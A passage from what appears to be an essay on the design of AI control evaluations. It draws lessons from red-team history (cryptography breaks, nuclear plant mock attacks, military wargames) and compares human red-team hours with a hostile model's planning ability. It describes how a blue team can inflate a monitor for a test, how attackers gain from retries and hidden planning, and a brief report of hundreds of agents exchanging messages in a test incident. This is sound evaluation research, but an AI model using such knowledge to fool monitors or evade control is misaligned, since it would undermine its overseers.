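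A few months earlier, in February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM had broken Rainbow, a digital signature scheme proposed in 2005 that had reached the third round of the same competition as a finalist. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, he recovered a secret key at the lowest security level in 53 hours on average. Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* cites both cases as evidence that surprising breakthroughs happen in this field.

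They are also a selected pair, since schemes that survive another year don't get written up. The Leuven attack did not affect the four algorithms that NIST had already chosen as standards. A long record of failed attacks is still some evidence of security. If the chance of a break falls as $K/t$, and we assume $K = 1$ for lack of a better estimate, a scheme that has survived eleven years has about an 8% chance of being broken in its twelfth. Under that assumption, the SIKE break was unlikely but not astonishing, and a scheme in its second year would have been much more likely to be broken.

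Cryptographers had advantages that a red team rarely has. The designs were public, the competition gave specialists a reason to attack them, and Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize for solving a small version of SIKE, which the new attack solved in less than five minutes. A defence still looked sound for eleven years under those conditions, so a month without a successful attack cannot rule out one that the red team hasn't thought of.

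### When a flat curve means that the search is over

A red team's results can look as if they have levelled off when they have not. Suppose a team finds three ways past a protocol in its first 10 hours, and the total is five after 20 hours, seven after 40 and nine after 80 (again, the numbers are invented). The curve flattens when plotted against hours, but each doubling of the time has added two, so the team should expect two more by hour 160. At this rate, the team would find nothing in the next 20 hours about half the time, so a blank 20 hours would give the developer little reason to call the search finished.

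A developer should also check that the team was still attacking. The Chalmers students' results showed a convincing plateau because the students had lost interest, and a red team that has used up its best ideas may spend its last week writing the report. Hours of actual attack are a better measure of effort than days since the start, provided that someone records them as they happen.

Some plateaus are real, because the $K/t$ result applies only when a system can receive far more different inputs than anyone has time to try. If a protocol allows a model only a few dozen kinds of action, a red team can try them all, and the failure rate for that list drops to zero. This is a good reason to keep a protocol small and the best argument for trusting a short test, but it is hard to know that the list is complete.

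A second red team provides another check, as Anderson's remark about testers implies. If a team with different training works separately and finds mostly the same failures as the first, there is probably not much left for people like them to find. If it quickly finds several new ones, the first team had reached its own limit rather than run out of failures to find. The outsiders who broke the image defences described earlier acted as a second team, after the defences' own designers had stopped finding new failures.

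Better tools can restart a search in two ways, with effects of very different sizes. A tool that only does the old work ten times faster is equivalent to ten times as many hours, so under the $K/t$ rule it adds about $2.3K$ new failures before the search slows down again. A developer could have predicted that from the earlier curve. A tool or idea that opens up a kind of attack nobody had tried starts a new curve at hour zero, with its own $K$, and the earlier results are almost no help in predicting it.

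DOT&E saw something like this plateau in 2016, but only for red teams that used simple techniques. Networks with correct settings and up-to-date patches could usually withstand those teams, so further testing of that kind would have found little. Red teams with more advanced techniques still got in and worked unnoticed for long periods.

AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes the same argument about artificial intelligence. AISLE sells security services and so has an interest in the conclusion, but it notes that a decade of continuous automated testing of the same software, including the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, is still producing findings. It expects each more capable AI model to expose flaws that earlier tools could not reach. For a control evaluation, this means that when a developer replaces the model behind the protocol with a more capable one, a plateau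 in the earlier red team's findings is full evidence only about the attacks that team knew how to look for.

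## What happened when nuclear plants could prepare for mock attacks

A defender who knows a test is coming can strengthen the defence for it and weaken it again afterwards. The result may then be misleading even if the red team had all the time and knowledge it needed, because the defence it attacked no longer exists. American nuclear power plants could do this for most of a decade, and government auditors later compared the plants that had prepared with those that apparently had not.

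The NRC began staging mock attacks on the plants in 1991. The attackers tried to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown in a real attack, while the plant's guards tried to stop them. Each plant had an evaluation about once every eight years. By the time the NRC suspended the programme after 11 September 2001, it had carried out 80 evaluations at 68 sites.

The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice of a mock attack because a plant cannot leave its reactor unprotected while its guards take part. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the normal guard force stays on duty during an exercise and a second force takes part in it. A plant needs time to assemble that second force, but a year is also long enough to give it special training, put up fences and add defensive positions. Plants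 did not have to tell the NRC about such preparations.

### Ten losses in 45 and 19 in 35

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations. In 45 cases, the plant had gone beyond its approved security plan by giving guards extra training or adding guards, barriers or defensive positions. In the other 35, it had apparently used only what the plan specified.

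| Defence used in the evaluation | Evaluations | Lost at least one mock attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Plants that prepared for the mock attacks lost less than half as often as plants that didn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if both groups were equally likely to lose. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 12 to 53 percentage points.

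These rates are per evaluation, and each evaluation could include several attacks. If there were three, with independent outcomes, a 54% chance of losing at least one would mean a 23% chance of losing any given attack, and a 22% chance would mean 8%. The lower, per-attack figures are more comparable to results from a control evaluation that counts single attempts.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that plants chose whether to prepare. A well-run plant might have prepared because it took security seriously, and might have won anyway. In that case, the gap overstates the effect of preparation. But plants that knew their defences were poor had the most to gain from preparing, and if many of the 45 were like that, the gap understates the effect.

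Preparation could have had no effect if the plants that prepared were already much stronger than the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong plants lose 10% of evaluations and weak plants lose 65%, whether or not they prepare. About 78% of the plants that prepared would then have to be strong, compared with about 20% of the rest. Such a sharp division is possible but would be remarkable, so preparation probably explains some of the gap.

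GAO's comparison also combines extra training, which gives guards more preparation, with extra guards and barriers, which make the defence larger. If the additional guards account for most of the difference in results, the figures mainly show the effect of a larger force rather than of more preparation.

Some plants may have been put in the wrong group. GAO found only 11 cases of extra guards in the reports, but an NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plan specified, on average 80% more. If the official was right, at most 28 evaluations had no extra guards (three of the first 55 and all 25 of the later ones), so at least seven of the 35 plants counted as unprepared had in fact prepared. If the 35 were spread evenly over the programme, about 23 of them would have prepared.

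Mistakes like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, because they put prepared plants in the comparison group. If only seven of the 35 plants in that group had prepared, and those seven lost 22% of the time like the other prepared plants, then the remaining 28 lost about 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the whole group.

If 23 plants were in the wrong group, the same calculation would have the remaining 12 losing about 14 times, which is impossibly more than one loss per plant. So if unrecorded extra guards were that common, they probably helped less than whatever the 45 plants had done. That would suggest that the gap came from training, barriers and defensive positions, or from differences between the plants themselves.

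This assumes that the omissions had nothing to do with who won. If inspectors mentioned a plant's preparations mostly when it had won, perhaps to explain a result they did not trust, that could explain part of the gap. GAO's figures are therefore decent evidence that a defender with a year's warning can look much better than one without, but they don't justify adding 32 points to the attacker's success rate in another test.

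### Attackers who held back

The mock attackers were also weaker than the ones the plants were supposed to be able to stop. The NRC never used several of the capabilities in its design basis threat. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that including them would have made the exercises too rigorous, and that the attackers would then have won too often and the programme might have been abolished. The NRC planned to include every capability in a second round of evaluations that began in 2000, but by September 2001 none of those evaluations had included them all.

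The official's fear was reasonable. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long campaigned for stricter security. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that 27 of the first 57 plants tested had failed by 1998, although they had strengthened their security beforehand. By his account, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to close the programme, and the NRC closed it that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the evaluations, filed a formal dissent, other staff supported him, and the NRC reinstated the programme after the dispute reached the press.

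Lyman's count is hard to reconcile with GAO's. GAO counted 29 failures in all 80 evaluations, which would leave only two among the 23 that came after Lyman's 57. The plants may have improved that quickly, but it seems at least as likely that Lyman and GAO defined failure differently.

The two accounts also disagree about who played the attackers. Lyman recalls that the NRC provided them. GAO, working from the reports soon afterwards, found that plants used off-duty guards, guards from other companies' plants, and managers. The guards had trained to defend plants, not attack them, and the managers had little training in either. Some of them had an interest in seeing the plant win. Most participants carried rubber guns, and plant employees had to judge whether a shot had hit. In one exercise, the judges could not tell when anyone had fired.

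In the notation $s(a, d)$, the evaluations often used an attacker $a$ weaker than the expected one and a defence $d$ stronger than the everyday one. Both errors lower the attacker's success rate, so even the 54% figure is probably too low for a plant that used only its planned defences against an attacker with every capability in the design basis threat.

### Improvements that have to stay

After an evaluation, a plant could return to its usual defences. The NRC could not object, because it could enforce only the plant's security plan, which did not include the extra measures. In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise, though the ban does not seem to have covered extra training. Only eight evaluations followed before the suspension, too few to show what difference the ban made.

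The Department of Energy also gave its nuclear sites up to a year's notice and let them strengthen their defences for the exercise. It dealt with the problem by requiring sites to make every such improvement part of their permanent security plans, and inspectors came back to check that the improvements were still there. A plant can afford a lot of extra guards for a week, but if it has to keep them, it will add only those it is willing to pay for every year.

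The rule works best for things that an inspector can count, such as guards and fences. Skill is harder to maintain by rule, because people who rehearsed for months before an exercise will lose some of their skill afterward, whatever their security plan requires. The department's schedule helped, because its regulations called for an exercise at every site once a year. Its officials told GAO that sites had to keep up their standards because the next drill was never more than a few months away. The department also used attackers trained in offensive tactics, tested every capability in its design basis threat, and often went beyond it.

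GAO recommended that the NRC either keep its ban or adopt the department's rule. A test under the ban shows roughly how well a plant was defended before anyone warned it, while a test under the department's rule shows how well the site will be defended from then on, which is usually what a regulator needs to know. The NRC did not comment on the recommendation, but it complained that GAO's review was "of a historical nature" and neglected the changes the NRC had made since September 2001.

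The same thing can happen with a monitor for an AI model. A blue team that knows the date of a control evaluation might set the monitor to flag far more actions than staff could review in an ordinary week, and bring in extra people to review them. If the developer then goes back to the usual settings, the measured success rate no longer describes the monitor in use. Under the Department of Energy's rule, the developer would have to deploy the version it tested, with the same number of reviewers, and someone would later check that it had done so.

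### What the guards could work out

In November 2004 the NRC launched a redesigned programme that tested each plant every three years, used laser equipment instead of rubber guns, and gave 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date. GAO observed three of the new inspections and reported in 2006 that the guards could still learn things about an attack that real attackers would try to hide. In one case, somebody failed to protect information about the planned scenario, and the guards may have done better as a result. The NRC also used the same timetable for day and night attacks in every exercise GAO observed. The attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began, so the guards could guess roughly when to expect them.

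At one plant, the guards seem to have relied on the design basis threat itself. In two of three mock attacks, they left their outside positions and moved indoors once they had accounted for as many attackers as the threat included. This left nobody covering the hole the attackers had made in the perimeter. This made sense in an exercise whose rules limited the number of attackers, but in a real attack more people might have come through the hole.

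The attackers reached their targets in both of those attacks, but it was unclear whether the guards had hit them first, partly because of trouble with the lasers. The NRC decided to inspect the plant again. The plant's owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on security in the six months between the inspections. It raised guard posts that had been at ground level, demolished several buildings that could have hidden attackers, and put more guards inside the vital areas. The NRC concluded that the plant had defended itself adequately the second time.

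This was also expensive preparation for a test, but most of it would last after the inspectors left, because a plant cannot easily rebuild a demolished building. The second result was therefore a better guide to the plant's future security than the first, whereas the earlier result is the better guide when a plant borrows guards for a week.

An NRC background paper from 2026 describes the present procedure. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, studying its defences and running table-top drills. They give attack scenarios to the mock attackers, who work out a detailed plan for the inspectors to approve. The plant then receives this plan, because its staff have to prepare instructions for the people who referee the exercise.

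The exercise takes place two weeks later. During the gap, the attackers rehearse, and the plant can challenge any part of the scenario it considers unrealistic, too vague or outside the design basis threat. From 2027 the gap will be three weeks, a change the NRC made in response to outside comments.

The extra week could help either side. The attackers get 50% more time to rehearse, but the plant also gets more time to argue about the scenario. Some plant employees know the attack plan during this period, so it has longer to reach the guards. The change probably favours the attackers if the plan stays secret, but if it leaks, even a few hours' notice would be enough to help the guards.

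### Who writes the attack

Plants now win most exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, of which the NRC judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. One of the 18 inspections was at a fuel facility, not a power plant. Lyman estimates that 5–10% of plants still fail each year. These rates are not directly comparable with those of the 1990s, but attackers are now better trained and the design basis threat is stronger, so much of the improvement is probably real.

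The industry wanted a larger part in designing the exercises. In March 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that the NRC specify what an attack should include and then approve a scenario written by the plant. In July the institute asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants. It repeated that request in September but said it would accept plant-written scenarios if the NRC refused. President Trump had meanwhile ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors.

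In February 2026, the NRC's staff recommended the more modest option to the commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The NRC would still choose the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, but any plant that wished could write the rest of the scenario, subject to the NRC's approval. King, the agency's executive director for operations, expected most if not all plants to do so. NRC staff would then spend 32 hours on the scenarios at each inspection instead of 96.

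The staff also wanted to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and to stop treating a lost exercise as a formal finding against the plant. They thought the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. Industry representatives agreed that dropping the findings would shift attention from passing to improving. This argument has some merit, because exercises involve pauses and simulations that can distort the outcome, and the risk of a formal failure gives a plant reason to dispute the scenario instead of learning from it. Plants already write the scenarios for their emergency drills, and the staff hoped plants might explore conditions the NRC had not traditionally tested.

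But a plant that writes the scenario has a much greater advantage than one that merely knows the date. Within the limits the NRC sets, it can steer the attack towards places where its guards are strong, without telling the guards anything. King's paper acknowledged that the quality of scenarios might vary and that people might question the exercises' independence. The staff also planned to consider a scoring system, drafted by the industry, that would cap how many of the threat's capabilities a single scenario could use, and they planned to stop testing some tactics that were hard to simulate fairly. The Department of Energy has a similar scoring system, and an exercise that uses every capability at once may be unrealistic. But both changes would limit the attacker while the defender gained more say over the attack.

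In early April 2026, the commissioners approved the plants' larger role in writing scenarios and the new way of describing outcomes, according to the decision memo, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). They rejected the staff's proposal for two NRC-run exercises per inspection and kept the number at one. They also made a change that went well beyond the staff's recommendations. After the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant itself conducts. The staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for this change.

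The NRC justified the wider overhaul by citing its 25 years of experience and said that inspections would need about half the previous resources (*Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, 2026). It also told reporters that the update reflected the strong security already in place at the plants. Lyman told the same reporters that the new exercises would be a "dog-and-pony show, akin to a professional wrestling match" (Bangor Daily News, 2026). He pointed out elsewhere that the industry had proposed much the same arrangement before September 2001 and that Orrik had dismissed it as a rubber stamp.

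Lyman also doubts that the decision is legal. A 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct" security evaluations that include mock attacks at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Lawyers would have to settle whether observing a plant's own exercise satisfies that law, but the NRC's background paper makes the conflict of interest clear. It names three safeguards in the exercises the NRC leads: independent attackers, standard laser equipment that the NRC supplies, and scenarios that it writes. None of these applies when the NRC observes an exercise run by a plant.

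The mock attackers have never been fully independent. Industry bodies manage the two teams that play them, though NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise. But unless the transition plan provides replacements for these safeguards, a plant could choose the attackers, write their plan and run the exercise from 2029, while the NRC observes.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declined significantly, but a decline may be hard to detect. If the guards win nearly every exercise, they may be very good, or the plants may be writing easy attacks, and the NRC will no longer run its own exercises that could tell these apart. It will also have stopped recording which exercises were ineffective. GAO could compare prepared with unprepared plants in 2003 because the old reports, though incomplete, recorded who had lost.

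## What wargames show when one side is restricted or better rehearsed

A nuclear plant that writes its own attack scenario can settle much of the result before an exercise begins. Wargame organisers can also influence the result this much halfway through, by restricting what one side may do. The American military did this in 2002, in its largest joint experiment up to that time. The commander of the restricted side recorded each restriction and how much he thought it mattered. At the US Army's National Training Center, the imbalance comes mainly from practice, because visiting units fight a resident enemy that uses the same ground all year.

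### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the experiment, and Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command counted more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, some in the field and others running computer simulations. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, puts the cost at $250 million in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. According to Myers, the hypothesis was that an American force of 2007 should be able to defeat a determined enemy of that year quickly. The force would have a better joint headquarters, a detailed analysis of the enemy called an "operational net assessment", and a plan that used diplomacy and economic pressure as well as weapons.

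The experiment tested the methods of the American side, Blue, so the enemy side, Red, had much the same job as the red team in a control evaluation. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts Blue at 350 people and Red at 90. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, had some reason to be wary. In a game the year before, the referees had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. This time General William Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, promised free play and said Red could win.

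Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper struck first, attacking Blue's fleet with missiles from land, ships and aircraft and with speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, 19 ships sank in five or ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) puts the number at 16. The referees officially recorded four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

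According to Van Riper, the referees reached that number by working backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. He described this in a secret report, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in April 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

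The report also lists the restrictions on Red. It usually gives the organisers' reason for each one and Van Riper's rating of how much it would affect an assessment of Blue's methods.

| Restriction on Red | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No interference with Blue's deployment in the 17 days before play began | Blue could not revise its orders during that time | Moderate |
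| No major attacks between 9 pm and 9 am, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game all day and night | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the enemy commander | Significant |
| From 29 July, the exercise director's guidance replaced Van Riper's decisions | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |

The night rule covered half of every day. Zenko writes that it barred both sides from attacking, but the organisers changed it twice in the first week. The 29 July version let Blue start a fight on land, while Red could only defend itself.

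After 29 July, the organisers largely controlled both sides. They had Red switch on its air-defence radars and let Blue strike its air defences, and they planned to turn off any defences that survived. On 5 August, Blue found it could not gather enough strength to take four defended islands, so the organisers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also could not find Red's commander. From the same day, the organisers scripted his location daily until his planned death on 9 August.

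### The case for restricting Red

Kernan gave his side at a Pentagon briefing that September, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The experiment required real paratroopers and marines to carry out landings, and because the country was at war in Afghanistan, he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. The ban on chemical weapons therefore prevented a defeat that would have resulted only from the exercise's schedule.

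He also had a good explanation for the loss of the fleet. The real ships in the exercise had to keep to fixed lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. This put Blue's simulated fleet within sight of the shore, whereas the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also begun firing at civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched part of them off. Red's best result was therefore partly due to restrictions on Blue.

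Van Riper's report addresses part of this. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience recounted the losses without the hits by air-launched missiles, because Blue's simulated ships had been unable to shoot those missiles down. The new count was one ship lower. However, the recount did not correct for the fleet's position.

Red also had an advantage in knowledge. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things. Guards at nuclear plants had a similar advantage, because they could guess when the mock attackers would come.

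Other parts of the defence are weaker. The organisers gave three reasons for forbidding chemical weapons: the enemy commander's character, the secrecy of Blue's likely response, and the shortage of time. Van Riper replied that the character they had given him was clearly willing to use such weapons if Blue invaded. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that an experiment differs from free play because experimenters change one thing at a time and observe the result. His description of experiments is fair, but it doesn't fit this one, which by Myers's count covered 11 concepts and 73 other initiatives at once.

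Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report that the organisers restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. This admission is especially strong evidence because the command had publicly defended the experiment.

### What the experiment could still show

Some of the exercise's results are still useful, even though its last two and a half weeks were scripted. Red's first strike showed that Blue's staff had failed to see an attack coming. Blue's own intelligence summary of 15 July had noted training for a simultaneous attack on a valuable American target, and on 26 July Red openly rehearsed its air attack with two-thirds of the aircraft. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment under Kernan, could watch both sides. He told reporters that the operational net assessment had failed, and that Bell, the general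 commanding Blue, had sensed the danger when his staff had not. The faults in the simulation hardly affect this finding, because it does not depend on how many ships sank.

The organisers could also learn whether their equipment worked. One new system let Blue's commander, aboard a moving aircraft, plan with more than 400 other people, and he lost contact for only about 15 minutes. An engineer can check that without an enemy who is free to choose its own actions, but the check doesn't show whether the system would work while an enemy was trying to disrupt it.

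The experiment could not show that Blue's methods would defeat an enemy who was free to respond. Zenko reports that Blue applied the lessons of Red's first attack and fended off its later attacks. Blue may well have improved with practice, but the organisers were restricting Red over the same period, so nobody can now separate the two effects.

Van Riper thought the organisers could honestly describe the event only as training. They claimed more than that, though less than their critics sometimes suggest. Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Myers concluded that American forces could not yet fight in the new way on the scale the command wanted, but could do so within the decade if the command got what it recommended. Testing that forecast required an opponent free to choose its own moves, which the experiment had stopped providing on its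 sixth day.

### An enemy that never goes home

Since 1981, Army units have gone to the National Training Center in the California desert to fight mock battles against a resident regiment that plays the enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted fourteen visits a year in 1989. If the regiment fought about six battles per visit, which was typical in that decade, it fought about 84 a year. A unit that visited every 18 months, as American units did in the late 1990s, would average four a year.

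In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, a 1999 essay, Colonel John Rosenberger reports that the resident opposing force he then commanded won almost every battle, with the oldest fighting equipment in the active Army. He gave more credit to the regiment's training than to its knowledge of the ground, because about 40% of his soldiers were new each year. The regiment kept the same teams together, repeated a few basic drills, and made every leader pass an examination before taking part in a battle. Visiting brigades were often collections of units that had rarely trained together.

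Rosenberger was praising his own regiment, and his explanations for its success are hard to separate from home advantage. His training programme centred on walking the terrain, which only a resident unit can do every week.

The Army has published figures on losses rather than a win rate. In *A Preliminary Analysis of National Training Center Force-On-Force Performance*, Nichols (1987) examined the records of 64 battalion-sized forces that trained at the center between 1982 and 1985.

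| Visitors' task | Share of visitors' vehicles lost | Visitors' vehicles lost per resident vehicle lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 45% | 2.87 |
| Defence | 54% | 0.51 |

Nichols concluded that the residents did much better in both roles. Attackers usually lose more than defenders, and even the visitors destroyed about two vehicles for each one they lost when defending, so the useful comparison is between the two sides' attacks. When attacking, the residents lost about two vehicles for every one they destroyed, and the visitors lost nearly three.

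Even this comparison is rough, because the scenarios differed. Visitors faced a whole regiment when defending, which gave them many targets, but when attacking they faced only a company until the summer of 1984 and most of a battalion after that. Since the visitors did worse in attack even though the defending force was small for most of the period, the figures suggest that the residents were better.

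However, two of the resident battalions went through a short version of the visitors' programme, and their results in the two kinds of battle they fought were not substantially different from everyone else's. If living there were a large advantage in any role, they should have stood out. They may have been less practised at fighting as Americans than at imitating a Soviet force. Two battalions are also a very small sample, and the visitors' loss ratios in attack varied so much (standard deviation 2.07) that an average of two battalions could have been close to zero without clearly differing from the rest.

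Nobody seems to have measured the home advantage properly, which would require sending the resident force to fight somewhere else. But a visiting unit will score lower than it would against an equally skilled enemy that was also new to the desert. A commander who loses five out of six battles there therefore cannot conclude that he would lose the same share in a war.

Two visitors can still be compared with each other, provided that they faced the same enemy under the same rules. Often they did not.

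### Prior training and an enemy that eases off

Some evidence suggests that units that train more at home do better at the centre. A draft report for the Army Research Institute, *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, describes a 1992 project which confirmed that the distance a unit's vehicles had driven in home training helped to predict how its brigade performed. Mileage is a crude measure, and a well-run unit might drive more and also fight better for other reasons.

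Commanders' own ratings of their training look much less useful. In the Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*, two Army officers, Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky, compared those ratings with observers' scores from 56 more recent battles and found a correlation of −0.009, practically zero. Units with more experienced leaders and better-maintained equipment did better. But 56 battles, even if independent, are too few to rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.25, so the ratings may be slightly useful.

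Bate and Lipsky point out a more serious problem. The centre's staff often adjust the enemy's strength to suit the visiting unit. Suppose a well-trained unit would score 60 against the full enemy and a badly trained one 30 (the figures are invented). If the staff take away some of the enemy's artillery for the second unit, it might score 55. The two scores would then differ by only 5 points, even though the difference in training was worth 30.

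Restricting the simulated enemy was routine by the late 1990s. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) surveyed battalion commanders who had trained at the Army's three combat training centres, and 47% of the 96 who replied thought their units had been only somewhat or marginally ready. The centres responded by limiting the enemy's mines, obstacles, artillery, chemical weapons and tactics. They also capped the number of vehicles that enemy scouts could destroy with artillery at night, so that the visiting units would have enough left to start their mission in the morning. The referees of Millennium Challenge reasoned in much the same way when they decided how many ships had sunk.

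An Army official told GAO that many commanders went home with an unrealistically high opinion of their units. The enemy they faced had practiced more than their units but had fewer weapons than it should have, and the score did not show how much the missing weapons offset the extra practice.

The training centre in Germany dealt with the problem differently. Some units arrived out of practice after peacekeeping in Bosnia, so the staff gave them several days to train undisturbed before they faced the attacker. Officials thought this helped a good deal in the later battles. The units were better prepared and the attacker was no weaker, so the battles were still a fair measure of what the units could do after the extra training.

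### Training games and testing games

Holding back the enemy is often right in training. A sparring partner should go easier on an exhausted beginner, who will learn little from being knocked out in the first minute. But if an opponent held back in a title fight, the crowd couldn't judge from the result who was the better boxer.

A training game succeeds if it makes the players better. Its organisers can stop play, coach one side, revive forces that were killed and try again, and they should choose an enemy that the players can learn from. Cash, a former commander of the National Training Center, explained at the Department of Defense briefing that soldiers in the centre's resident force may act freely, but that their commander is part of the conditions the centre sets for visiting forces. His main job is to give the visitors a particular problem, and beating them is secondary.

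A testing game succeeds if its result is a good estimate of what would happen outside the game. The organisers have to set each side's limits beforehand and then not interfere, particularly when the result is unwelcome. If a referee helps whichever side is losing, outcomes look more alike than they should, and helping only the defence makes defences look stronger than they are.

One event can serve both purposes if the organisers keep them apart. In *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, Grossman (1995) proposed a method for choosing experiments that suited the centre, and thought that its stressful battles could help show what new equipment the Army needed. The organisers in 2002 had trouble because they wanted both to complete a rehearsed landing and to test Blue's methods against an enemy who might prevent the landing.

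A control evaluation is a testing game, because a developer wants to use the success rate as evidence about its safeguards. As in the Millennium Challenge 2002 wargame, whoever can overrule the red team during the test can determine the result.

The developer may restrict the red team if the restrictions come from the threat model and everyone knows them before the start. This rules out adding a ban on the third day because an attack worked. Practice rounds, in which the blue team gets coaching and second chances, should come before the scored test and not count towards its result.

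A developer will sometimes have good reason to rule out a successful attack and continue the evaluation, as the wargame's organizers did when they refloated the fleet. Suppose it has booked twelve reviewers for a week, and the red team gets past the protocol in the first hour. Sending everyone home would waste the rest of the week, and the developer could still learn something about its other safeguards by continuing without that attack. It should then report the first hour as the result for the protocol, and the rest of the week as a test of what would happen if that attack were impossible. With a list like Van Riper's, giving each restriction, the reason for it and its likely effect on the conclusion, readers could check whether the developer had reported the two results separately. Van Riper's list came out 22 years after the exercise, and a developer's would be more useful if it were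 published with the results.

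## Whether human red-team hours can stand in for a model's preparation

When evaluators report that people spent 200 hours preparing attacks, they are using those hours as a proxy for how well a hostile model could plan, but there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other. The resident regiment in the California desert had less of this problem because it was imitating Soviet soldiers, who read, drove and slept at about the same rate as American ones. Human red-team hours overstate a model's ability to plan in some ways and understate it in others.

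### Where people have the advantage

A human red team can usually try again after an attack fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team tries thirty attacks and a referee tells it whether each one worked. Three work, and the team correctly reports that it beat the protocol. If the company would shut a model down after one failed attack, a model with the same thirty ideas and no way to tell which ones work would have only a 10% chance of succeeding.

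A red team also plans in private. Its members can discuss a problem, keep notes that the blue team doesn't read, and return to the problem the next day. A deployed model may have to plan during work that the company records, perhaps with no memory from one task to the next. Evaluators who use human hours to represent such a model should ask how many of those hours were spent on things the model could not do.

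### Where models have the advantage

A model can read a long manual much faster than a person can, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Semafor reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, took part in one incident that began during a test. Investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. In one hour, 700 agents work a combined 700 hours, about as many as a full-time employee works in four months.

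Copies of one model share knowledge and habits, though, so they will tend to have the same ideas, and 700 copies are much less useful than 700 different people. Copies also make the Common Criteria points system less reliable, because it scores an attack partly by elapsed time.

Models get a great deal of preparation from their training data, which the preparation budget doesn't count. It doesn't count a professional red-teamer's years of experience either. The model a company later deploys may also be more capable than the one its red team was imitating.

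### A network that would take people 20 hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. These are tests of ability, not control evaluations, but they are a rare case in which testers have published how long a task takes humans when models have also attempted it.

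According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), a cyber range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

If the estimate is right, Mythos Preview was less reliable than a competent person with 20 hours. Such a person should finish about half the time, and probably more often with a little extra time, whereas the model failed in seven of ten runs. In those seven runs it completed about 18 steps on average, a little over half the total.

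Retries also help the attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who could make ten attempts without consequences would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The 30% is therefore a result for one model at one token limit.

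The April figure soon went out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's partners had received the newer version, so anyone who judged the partners' model by the April figure would have underestimated it.

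### Twelve runs out of twelve

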